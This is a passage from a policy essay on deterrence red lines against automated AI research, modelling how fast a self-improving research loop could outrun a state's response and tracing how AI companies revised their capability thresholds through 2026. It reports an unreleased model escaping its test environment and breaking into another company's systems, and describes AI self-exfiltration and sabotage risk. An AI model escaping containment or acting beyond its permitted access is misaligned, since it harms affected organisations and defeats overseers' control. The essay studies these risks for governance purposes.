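The Chinese response to the CNAS report suggests how a one-sided threat would be received there. The state-owned *Global Times* published an editorial, *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, that called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It presented the report as American "technology containment" turning from a contest over rules into fantasies of force, and warned that any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids might be labelled a strategic threat next. Stokes was writing for a think tank and the editorial was propaganda, so the exchange is weak evidence of what either government would do in a crisis. Still, the editorial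 treated the report as a matter of who would be allowed to win, and did not tell its Chinese readers that both countries might have reason to avoid a particular kind of research.

A limit that also bound American laboratories would be harder to describe that way. It would be harder to win support for in Washington too, where, according to Mazarr, officials and AI leaders assume that the United States is ahead and can stay ahead. If they are right, a line that both countries observed would probably stop American laboratories first.

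## How much time a state would have to respond

A state can enforce a red line only if it can detect and confirm a crossing, decide how to respond, and act before disruption would no longer help. If it can't respond in time, the line is set too late, even if it marks the danger perfectly.

The debate over MAIM has produced hardly any figures for how long the four steps would take, but it is possible to say what makes them long or short. Detection is probably the hardest to predict, since companies may keep their best research systems to themselves. Even a company's own government may learn late how far the company has automated its research, and a foreign intelligence service starts with less information. In April 2025, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) noted that the American and British AI institutes tested models only before public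 release and had no way to track those used inside companies. In autumn 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Clark and others, found that reporting rules still either covered internal research poorly or did not specify what companies had to report.

According to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), a chart that OpenAI published that year shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and about $600 by late August. He guessed that the steep part of the rise began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, anyone who judged OpenAI by its public models was more than a month behind.

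A jump in spending does not prove that AI systems have taken over the research, so analysts would want a second source before they told a president that a rival had crossed the line. Leaders would then have to decide what evidence justifies an attack, unless they had settled that beforehand. Acting can also be slow, because a state that starts with mild sabotage, as Hendrycks and Khoja advise, has to wait after each step to see whether it worked.

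Disruption may also stop helping earlier than expected. Clymer and colleagues describe an AI system that copies itself onto the internet, or is stolen, and keeps improving itself for months or years before it becomes dangerous. Sabotaging the original datacenter would not affect the copy.

### Estimates of how long a recursion would take

Hendrycks estimates that an intelligence recursion would take months. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time for a recursion to produce superintelligence at months to years, which they think would give rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. They describe the opposing view, that nobody could respond in time, as a claim about "days to weeks". That figure comes from their paraphrase of an argument they credit to David Abecassis, and MIRI's essay gives no figure.

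The two sides are therefore closer than "months to years" and "days to weeks" suggest. A recursion that took four months would fit Hendrycks's estimate but would end before a state that needed five months could respond. The estimate of months to years also covers more time than a rival could use, because it runs from the start of the recursion to superintelligence. A rival may notice the recursion only after it has begun, and disruption may stop helping before superintelligence arrives.

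Delaney also expects a takeoff to last months to years, and thinks this would probably give China time to notice an American takeoff and respond. China might miss a faster takeoff, while the United States might never gain a decisive lead from a slower one. The main exception he sees is an unexpected jump, such as one from a large algorithmic breakthrough, but he thinks this would be surprising because progress has been so steady.

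Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a recursion might be too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line. In that case, they say, the inspections that MAIM is meant to bring about could support earlier red lines with wider safety margins. The width needed depends on how fast the recursion runs.

### A model of the feedback loop

Economists have a standard way to model the loop, which Chan and colleagues apply to AI. (One of their co-authors, Tom Davidson, has done much of the earlier work on it.) Suppose that a developer keeps the same chips and improves only its software. Call the quality of the software *A* and the research effort *E*. The speed of progress is then

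dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at once, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as the company can hire. Once AI systems do all of it, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, because doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. Substituting this into the equation makes the growth rate of *A* proportional to A^(λ−β).

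Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on the ratio λ/β, called the "returns to research effort", or *r*. If *r* is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before.

Chan and colleagues take their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied the history of three subfields of AI research and found central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, and with these values each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the last. Software improvements alone currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. If AI took over all the research today, the first doubling would take 4.5 months, the second about 3.4, and the third 2.6. The ninth would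 take about two weeks. After those 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is now.

The time to a tenfold speedup is sensitive to *r*. With β held at its average, it would rise from 17 months to about 31 if *r* were 1.2, and fall to about nine if *r* were 1.9. That range is consistent with Hendrycks and Khoja's "months to years".

The estimates of *r* are uncertain, however. In two of the three subfields, the 90 percent range extends below 1, so the data cannot rule out a loop that fades. Ho and Whitfill had to measure research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield, which is a rough proxy. The data also come from years when companies were rapidly adding chips, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from more computing power. If so, the true *r* is lower. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements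 that developers make after a model's main training, which could make the true *r* higher.

The 17 months may also be too long because the calculation assumes that the loop starts at today's pace. Frontier companies now employ thousands of people, but Chan and colleagues expect "millions" of automated researchers, at least two million. Chan and colleagues' figure comes from dividing the amount of text OpenAI's chips can generate in a day by the amount a model typically generates to do one researcher's daily work. If even part of the increase in researchers came suddenly, the first doubling could take much less than 4.5 months.

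### Whether chips and time would slow the loop

The most common objection to models like this is that research needs chips as well as researchers. A million automated researchers cannot test all their ideas if the chips can run only a few thousand experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labor can replace computing. In their basic model, it does so fairly easily, so an intelligence explosion remains possible. Labor is a poor substitute in another version, which assumes that researchers have to run experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues take this second version to mean that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. They argue that better algorithms would not remove the obstacle, because they reduce the computing needed for experiments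 and for training runs in the same proportion.

The disagreement is therefore about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows. Small experiments may mislead researchers about what works at large scale, but researchers already extrapolate from very small ones and could get better at it. Developers use a lot of computing for experiments. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs. This shows that OpenAI values experiments, but not that a shortage of them would stop progress.

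If chips limit the speed of automated AI research, a rival can speed up only by getting more of them, which takes years of manufacturing and construction that a deterring state can watch with spies and satellites. Destroying chips would also slow the research directly. But if labor can replace computing power, a rival could speed up a great deal inside buildings it already has.

Each trip around the loop also takes time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the generation time and shows that growth cannot run away to infinity unless this time shrinks rapidly toward zero. Training a frontier model can now take three months or more. The third doubling in the schedule above takes less time than that, so the developer would have to improve an existing model or shorten its training runs. Chan and colleagues think both are possible but do not know how far either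 could go.

Progress might also come in a spurt and then stall. Suppose a training process has two parts that use equal amounts of computing, and AI systems are good at improving only one of them. Even if they cut that part's computing to zero, the whole process would become only twice as efficient. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect such spurts because AI is likely to help more with the parts of research where checking whether a change worked takes few resources. A rival that saw a spurt begin could mistake it for the start of an explosion.

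### How far automation had gone in 2026

The model above assumes that AI does all the research. In 2026 it did part of it, and the share was rising quickly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's in-house research by August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed the work with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues date the rise from March. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and outsiders cannot check them. Even so, a state that had treated the 1 percent in March as its signal, and needed five months to respond, would have been ready to act when the share was 26 percent.

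Other figures point the same way. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, compared Claude's choices of what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. This is some evidence against the idea, common among the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, that judgement will be much harder to automate than coding. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

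More automation does not necessarily mean that the loop can keep itself going. Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether it could. They define "self-sustaining acceleration" as AI progress that keeps speeding up without more people or chips. This requires better algorithms to make models more capable, more capable models to add to research effort, and the added effort to produce enough new algorithms to start a faster round.

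Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many tests. Based on past data, making training about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points to the index. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that a proportional increase in effort produces an equal proportional increase in efficiency. The loop would therefore sustain itself if each additional point on the index made research at least 15 percent more productive.

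They then estimated how much each point had sped up engineers so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Studies at that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported working about four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. For a gain of 15 percent per point, the staff would have had to report working more than nine times as fast.

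Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a lower one would put the loop even further from sustaining itself. But the 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and they think recent models have added more to research per point than earlier ones did. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, each of those points would have been worth about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. In a note that METR (2026) published in July, Cunningham and Whitfill, who both work at METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, called the calculation "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains have not yet reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

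The two papers also differ on the returns to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1, while the averages that Chan and colleagues use imply about 1.4. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Cunningham's team counts chips as part of research effort and Chan's counts only labor. But in Chan's model, a value of 1 would mean that progress continued at a steady pace after full automation, with no explosion. Judging how much time a red line would leave requires a better estimate of this number. The companies have most of the data for it, such as how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems.

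Outside tests have shown smaller gains. METR had six AI models try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human volunteers compete in public. The volunteers had already made the training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements. By METR's uncertain estimate, each further percentage point takes people about 16 hours and costs around $2,500. The AI models started from the volunteers' improved version, with up to $10,000 to spend, and had made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to robots that help to pick apples, because so far AI has mostly found the easy improvements. If better models can't find harder ones, the gains will run out quickly.

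Forecasters disagreed even before these results. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR study gave a 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective computing, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark was answering a different question and co-founded a company that is trying to build such a system, but the earlier forecasters would probably give different answers now.

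A government needs to stay alert even before the loop of AI improving AI can sustain itself, because companies are still adding chips and staff, and AI can improve very quickly with their help.

### A worked example

METR tracks how quickly AI systems are improving by estimating the longest tasks they can complete reliably, measured by the time a skilled person would need. That length doubled roughly every seven months at first. Anthropic's more recent estimate is about four months, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. According to Chan and colleagues, if the fastest of these rates continues, AI systems will be able by mid-2028 to complete tasks that take a person several months.

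Suppose that a state needs five months to respond, though a cautious reader should try other values. The red line then has to be low enough that AI would take at least five months to get from there to the danger level. If capability doubles at a constant rate, the danger level must be higher than the line by a factor of at least 2^(response time / doubling time). With a doubling time of four months, five months is 1.25 doublings, so the factor is 2^1.25, or about 2.4.

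| Doubling time | Factor for a 2-month response | Factor for a 5-month response | Factor for a 10-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 4 months | 1.4 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| 89 days | 1.6 | 3.3 | 10.7 |

If a state thinks AI becomes dangerous when it can complete research projects that take a skilled person six months, and the state needs five months to respond, it should draw the line at projects that take a skilled person less time. The line should be at about 3.7 months if the length of projects AI can complete doubles every seven months, 2.5 months if it doubles every four months, and 1.8 months if it doubles every 89 days.

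Halving the response time reduces the factor to its square root. At the fastest rate, a state that could respond in two and a half months would need a factor of only 1.8, and its line would restrict useful work much less. Settling in advance what evidence would justify a response is therefore very useful, and it does not require knowing more about AI.

The calculation also assumes that the government knows the danger level, which it does not. If it sets the level twice as high as it should, it loses one doubling time. With a doubling time of four months, that would leave only one of its five months. Task length is also only a rough guide to danger, since an AI that can do projects twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous.

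Some responses take far longer than any realistic red line would allow. Clymer and colleagues say that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. If a government waited until the line was crossed to start building safeguards that took two years, the line would have to sit at 1/64 of the danger level, even with a doubling time of four months. The government would have to start building these safeguards well before it could justify a threat of sabotage.

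### Why an accelerating loop needs a wider margin

All these factors are correct only if the doubling time stays the same. If it shrinks, more doublings fit into the same five months, and AI reaches the danger level before the state has finished responding.

A state's time to respond can shrink without an intelligence explosion. If a government set its red line when the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months, and the danger level was 1.6 times that line, AI would have taken nearly five months to go from the line to the danger level. At the rate METR measured in January 2026, it would take about nine weeks.

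If the loop takes hold, the doubling time will keep shrinking during the response. As a rough illustration, assume that growth in task length speeds up the way Chan and colleagues expect growth in software quality to, though nobody has shown that the two move together. During a five-month response, task length would then grow by a factor of 1.7 instead of 1.6 if the doubling time was seven months when the rival crossed the line. The factor would be 2.9 instead of 2.4 if the doubling time was four months, and 4.9 instead of 3.3 if it was 89 days.

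These increases are modest because they assume that the rival crosses the line just as the loop begins. If the loop has already cut the doubling time from four months to two when the rival crosses, the line would have to sit a factor of 18 below the danger level. If the doubling time has fallen to about six weeks, no factor would be large enough, because progress in the equation becomes infinite within five months. Real progress would not, and Chan and colleagues warn that such models break down at extreme speeds, since researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and chips can run only so fast. But such limits would not help a deterring state if AI passed the danger level before reaching them.

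A government therefore has to base the margin on the doubling time it expects when a rival crosses the line, which may be much shorter than the one it can measure when drafting the line. It would also be slow to notice the change, because estimating a doubling time takes results from several successive models. By the time enough models had come out to show that the pace had doubled, the state might have used up much of its five months.

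## How thresholds fixed in advance have fared since 2023

A government that drafted a red line for automated AI research now would be describing a danger before anyone had seen it, as others have done since 2023. Three leading AI companies have published thresholds for their own models. The United States and the European Union have attached legal duties to the amount of computing used to train a model, and a group of Chinese and Western scientists has proposed a line against AI systems that improve themselves. None of them was trying to deter a rival state, but they all wrote before they had the evidence, and most have since changed or dropped what they wrote.

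The companies' thresholds are promises that if a model reaches a certain capability, the company will put certain safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic published the first set, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and modelled its "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs) loosely on the US government's rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Models at the time needed ASL-2 safeguards. ASL-3 was for models that made catastrophic misuse much more likely or showed "low-level autonomous capabilities". Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined because it seemed too far from existing systems. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

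The first version of Anthropic's policy had no separate threshold for AI research. The company added one in October 2024 and had changed it four times by July 2026, when it published the ninth version of the policy.

| In force from | Threshold for automated AI research | What Anthropic said it would do at a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speeds up AI progress | Protect the model's weights from non-state thieves, and probably from states; make a case about the risk that the model pursues goals nobody intended |
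| March 2025 | The same two conditions, as separate thresholds | At the first, protect the weights from non-state thieves and make that case; at the second, protect them from states as well |
| February 2026 | A model could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one | Carry out its own published safety plans; recommend stronger safeguards to the whole industry |
| April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help | As in February |
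| July 2026 | As in April, but progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much | As in February |

### Thresholds that measured the wrong thing

Anthropic's first autonomy threshold covered AI systems that could copy themselves and keep running without human help. In October 2024 the company demoted it to a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing but no longer trigger the ASL-3 safeguards. In the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company explains that it had wanted "some threshold while we developed a better sense of potential threats", but had since concluded that these capabilities, at the level it first chose, did not call for ASL-3. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues predicted the same for any threshold set in the near term.

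The old line was in effect a provisional threshold. Anthropic adopted it as a placeholder and replaced it with the AI research threshold when it knew more. All of its models were at ASL-2 at the time, so the change did not remove safeguards from any of them. OpenAI made a similar change six months later. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company kept self-improvement among its "tracked" risks, which have established safety protocols, but listed autonomous replication as a "research" category, which it understood too poorly to manage that way.

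Anthropic's tests went out of date even faster than its thresholds. The original policy named particular evaluations, set a three-month interval between them, and required a sixfold margin in effective computing before a model reached a threshold. Anthropic later estimated that effective computing grew 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. At that rate, a sixfold margin covers about six months of progress, close to the five-month response time in the worked example above. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024, on the grounds that evaluation science could not establish how wide the margin should be.

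The company also admitted to some lapses under the first version of its policy (Anthropic 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, and it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin. It had also replaced the policy's placeholder tests for autonomy without first amending the policy, as one reading of the policy required. These failings were small, but the company had written the rule itself and was testing its own models, whereas a state would have to estimate the same margin for a rival's models.

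Computing looks like a more reliable measure, because a developer can count the operations (single additions or multiplications) in a training run without judging what the model can do. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce that risk. These thresholds aren't specific to AI research, and they rest on the assumption that models trained with more computing are more dangerous.

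That assumption weakens as algorithms improve. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that training efficiency improves about 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, developers need only a tenth of the computing for the same result after a little over two years. By early 2026, they could match a model that only just reached the American threshold in late 2023 while using only enough computing to reach the European threshold, which is a tenth as high.

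New training methods can abruptly make a fixed threshold miss highly capable models. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that many thresholds drafted before 2024 would have missed "reasoning" models, although these were plainly among the most capable in the world. Developers make such models by giving an existing model a large amount of further training, by trial and error, on problems it has to work through. Ball also points out that as the frontier advances, a fixed number covers more and more ordinary models, eventually including those of small firms that cannot afford to comply.

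Ball would regulate the companies that build the most advanced models instead of the models themselves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, reaches a milder conclusion: thresholds are "often imperfect but necessary," and lawmakers should provide for changing the numbers and, if needed, the measure itself.

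President Trump revoked the American executive order in January 2025, so its threshold disappeared for political reasons before anyone had corrected its technical faults. The European threshold is in Article 51 of the AI Act, and the European Commission can amend it without a new law.

### Lines that companies redefined as their models came close

In March 2025 Anthropic split its AI research threshold in two. The lower threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. To rule out that a model had reached it, the company had been willing to use an easier test of whether the model could carry out a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes this test as sufficient because a model that failed it would be well short of replacing a researcher.

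Within a year, on 10 February 2026, the company announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross AI R&D-4. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. As a precaution, it had already promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, the previous model.

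Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the entry-level threshold. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) kept a version of the higher threshold, which is met when two years of progress are compressed into one.

Anthropic had a reasonable case for dropping the lower line. It had tied that line mainly to the danger that a model with its own goals might interfere with the company's research, and a model's ability to do a junior employee's job was only an indirect sign of that danger. The new policy covers the danger separately, under a threshold for AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage. But the lower line was also the earlier one, and Anthropic dropped it just as the company was finding it hard to say its models were still below that level. The remaining AI research line would apply only once the pace of the whole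 field had doubled.

Readers soon noticed that the new wording was ambiguous. Doubling the rate of progress could mean that AI capabilities improve twice as fast, or that each researcher gets twice as much done. Researchers' output would double much sooner, because chips and experiments also limit progress. On that reading, Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold, even if the fourfold speed-up its staff reported that spring was exaggerated. In April Anthropic settled on the first meaning. Its website described the edit as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy, but the changelog acknowledged "some substantive changes".

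The April version gives an example of twice the normal progress. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective computing power grows ninefold. Two such years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, and the supply of chips still grows threefold, the algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one. A laboratory could therefore be improving its algorithms two and a half times as fast as before and still be below the threshold.

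The result also depends on what the company counts as progress. In 2025 Anthropic estimated normal yearly progress as 4.2-fold from chips, 2.8-fold from algorithms and threefold from improvements made after training, or about 35-fold in total. That compounds to roughly 1,000-fold over two years. The 2026 example leaves out improvements made after training and uses rounder numbers, so the gain that counts as a doubling is less than a tenth as large.

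In July Anthropic changed the test again. The April wording might have counted the threshold as crossed if AI was making progress much faster than it would otherwise have been, even if the actual rate stayed level or fell. This could happen if companies ran short of chips and automated research only made up the loss. The July version excludes this case by also requiring progress to be twice as fast as the best rate that developers sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much. Anthropic reasons that a level trend is more likely to continue than to take off. The company says it wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

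One part of this helps people outside the company, because they can at least estimate how fast AI progressed in the past, while nobody can observe how fast it would have progressed without AI. Still, requiring a developer to meet a second condition as well as the old one can only make a crossing later or less likely.

Anthropic does not appear to have reported crossing any version of the threshold by autumn 2026. Its clearest published finding, from February, concerned Opus 4.6 and the older, lower threshold. Anthropic also reported that Claude led 26 percent of its in-house research in August, but this does not settle whether the newer threshold has been crossed, because that threshold concerns the speed of progress rather than who does the work.

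The twofold test would make a poor red line for a state. The rate of progress has doubled when the time AI takes to double in ability has halved, for instance from four months to two. In the worked example, a state that began to respond at that point would need five months, during which the length of tasks AI can complete would grow nearly sixfold, even if progress sped up no further. Confirming that the threshold had been crossed would add to the delay. Anthropic can act on what it expects as well as what it observes, but a foreign government cannot check the company's expectations.

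OpenAI's equivalent threshold would be crossed later still. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework sets two levels for self-improvement. A model is "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. It is "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company make a generational improvement in its models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A fivefold speed-up lasting that long would convince almost anyone, but confirming it could use up most of the time a rival has to respond. If the pace of progress tripled, it could cross Anthropic's threshold and still fall well short of OpenAI's.

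*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes OpenAI for not explaining how a "superhuman research-scientist" differs from current models, which already outdo people at some narrow tasks. It also notes that outside bodies tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks and for deliberate underperformance, but that none assessed it for self-improvement, which leaves OpenAI to decide for itself whether it has crossed that line.

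Google DeepMind's lower threshold for AI research moved toward the same kind of evidence. In 2024, it was a model that could significantly speed up research at a leading laboratory. In the February 2025 version, it became a substantial acceleration of AI progress compared with historical rates. The higher threshold, full automation, still depended on what a model could do, although the company changed its description from automating the whole research pipeline to automating the work of any Google team that tries to improve AI.

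No company has announced that it reached its top threshold for AI research, but a dispute over OpenAI's top cybersecurity threshold, Critical, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a threshold has been crossed. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported a disagreement over whether this reached the Critical level, though neither side disputed the main facts of the break-in. Wildeford, who heads policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if it did not, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked. Another view was that reaching Critical might require a model to demonstrate a more severe kind of vulnerability, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

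In early August OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a different model, Astra. It noted that it had first published the framework in December 2023, "well before" models approached such levels. On 18 August it said it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In early September it confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model.

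OpenAI has also learned that a model can be dangerous before its release. Its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards before release for a High model, but during development only for a Critical one. The model that attacked Hugging Face was still in testing, and OpenAI had been treating its newest released model, GPT-5.6, as High. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI therefore promises stronger monitoring and containment at every stage of training. A state's red line that applied only once a rival released its model would also miss dangers that arise during development.

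### Promises that became weaker

Some revisions kept the threshold but changed the company's response to it. Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that its original scheme implicitly required a temporary pause in training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In October 2024 the company reaffirmed that it would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards.

By May 2025, a footnote in Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its own requirements if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act. In February 2026 this exception became the general approach. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and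 most of the demanding safeguards are in the second group.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model past the AI research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. This promise lasts only as long as the company believes it has a significant lead. In the second, all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the catastrophic risks, and Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival, though the company says it remains free to pause in other cases and would strongly consider it.

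Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. It had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the crossings turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It commissioned a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available before such studies could finish. Meanwhile, American politics had turned toward competitiveness and away from regulation. Some safeguards were also beyond any one company. RAND describes its highest standard for protecting model weights, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible".

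OpenAI had made its own exception in April 2025, when it first revised its Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune (2025), the company would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Previously, it had ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". It also stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warned readers not to rely on the company's own list of changes, which he found incomplete.

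Companies can also make smaller concessions at convenient times. In May 2025, the month it first put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect, Anthropic narrowed their scope so that they no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders or by insiders compromised by a foreign state. Until then, it had excluded only the most sophisticated state-compromised insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was misuse by large numbers of people, which theft by a few employees would not much affect. That may be right, but a company has little reason to look for such an argument until it has to pay for the safeguard.

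### The line that nobody has revised

The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024, including Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, do not appear to have changed their red line since. Under it, no AI system should copy or improve itself, or build new systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human "approval and assistance."

The Beijing line has lasted partly because nobody has to apply it. Anthropic counts research as "led" by Claude when people supervise only at a high level. People could disagree about whether such supervision amounts to "approval and assistance", and no one has the authority to decide. The companies revised their thresholds so often because employees had to decide whether they applied to each model. If the Beijing line had been used this way, its drafters would probably have had to define "improve", "approval" and "assistance" within a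 year or two.

It has one advantage over a compute threshold or a measured speed-up. Because it describes an activity, it would not go out of date if algorithms improved, and a laboratory could break it long before progress doubled. But the people who give the approval would work for the laboratory, and a rival state's concern is that the laboratory will approve too much.

### Whether the companies were learning or giving way

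The innocent explanation for all these changes is that the companies learned. They wrote the first versions when AI models were essentially chatbots, so those versions were unlikely to be right. Anthropic published the old versions alongside the new, gave reasons for most changes, and reported lapses that no outsider would have found. When it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold for biological weapons, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway.

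The other explanation is that companies loosen or drop thresholds when keeping to them would put the company at a disadvantage. Both companies' rules explicitly take competitors into account, so we don't have to guess at this motive. Anthropic calls its reason a "collective action problem", because if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This may be a good reason not to keep the promise, but it has no bearing on whether the threshold was in the right place.

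The largest changes came as models approached the lines, but I think this timing is weak evidence against the companies. A company learns most about a threshold when it first has to apply it, which is also when keeping the threshold starts to cost money, so a revision at that point could have either cause. The direction of the changes is more informative. If a company were only learning, some revisions should make its line stricter. Anthropic did add a threshold for help to state weapons programs in 2025, and in 2026 it gave its independent trust the power to demand outside reviews. For AI research, though, the 2026 revisions mostly moved the line further away. The exception is April's second condition, the replacement of all research staff, which only an extremely capable model would meet.

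The explanation differs with the kind of change. Learning explains the demotion of self-replication and the abandoned tests well, and the failure of compute thresholds to catch reasoning models can be explained without bad faith. The companies themselves attribute their weaker promises to competition. Either learning or competition could explain why Anthropic dropped the entry-level researcher line. Anthropic did have difficulty measuring it, but the 2025 policy already required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was safely below it. Anthropic could have kept both the line and that rule.

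*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, gives no overall verdict on the rewrite. GovAI thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that nobody will follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It thinks whether the rewrite does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

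### Why a state would pay more to change its mind

A company that sets a rule for itself can also change it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company's staff, customers and critics may trust it less afterward. But unlike a red line backed by a threat of attack, the old threshold has no rival research program built around its exact position, and nobody has to guess whether crossing it will provoke an attack.

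When a state changes a threat, other governments have to interpret the change. If it moves the line further away, a rival may conclude that it was bluffing, and if it moves the line closer, work that was acceptable last month becomes grounds for sabotage. The same nine versions in under three years, five of them in 2026, would look very different to Beijing or Washington if each version had changed the conditions for an attack.

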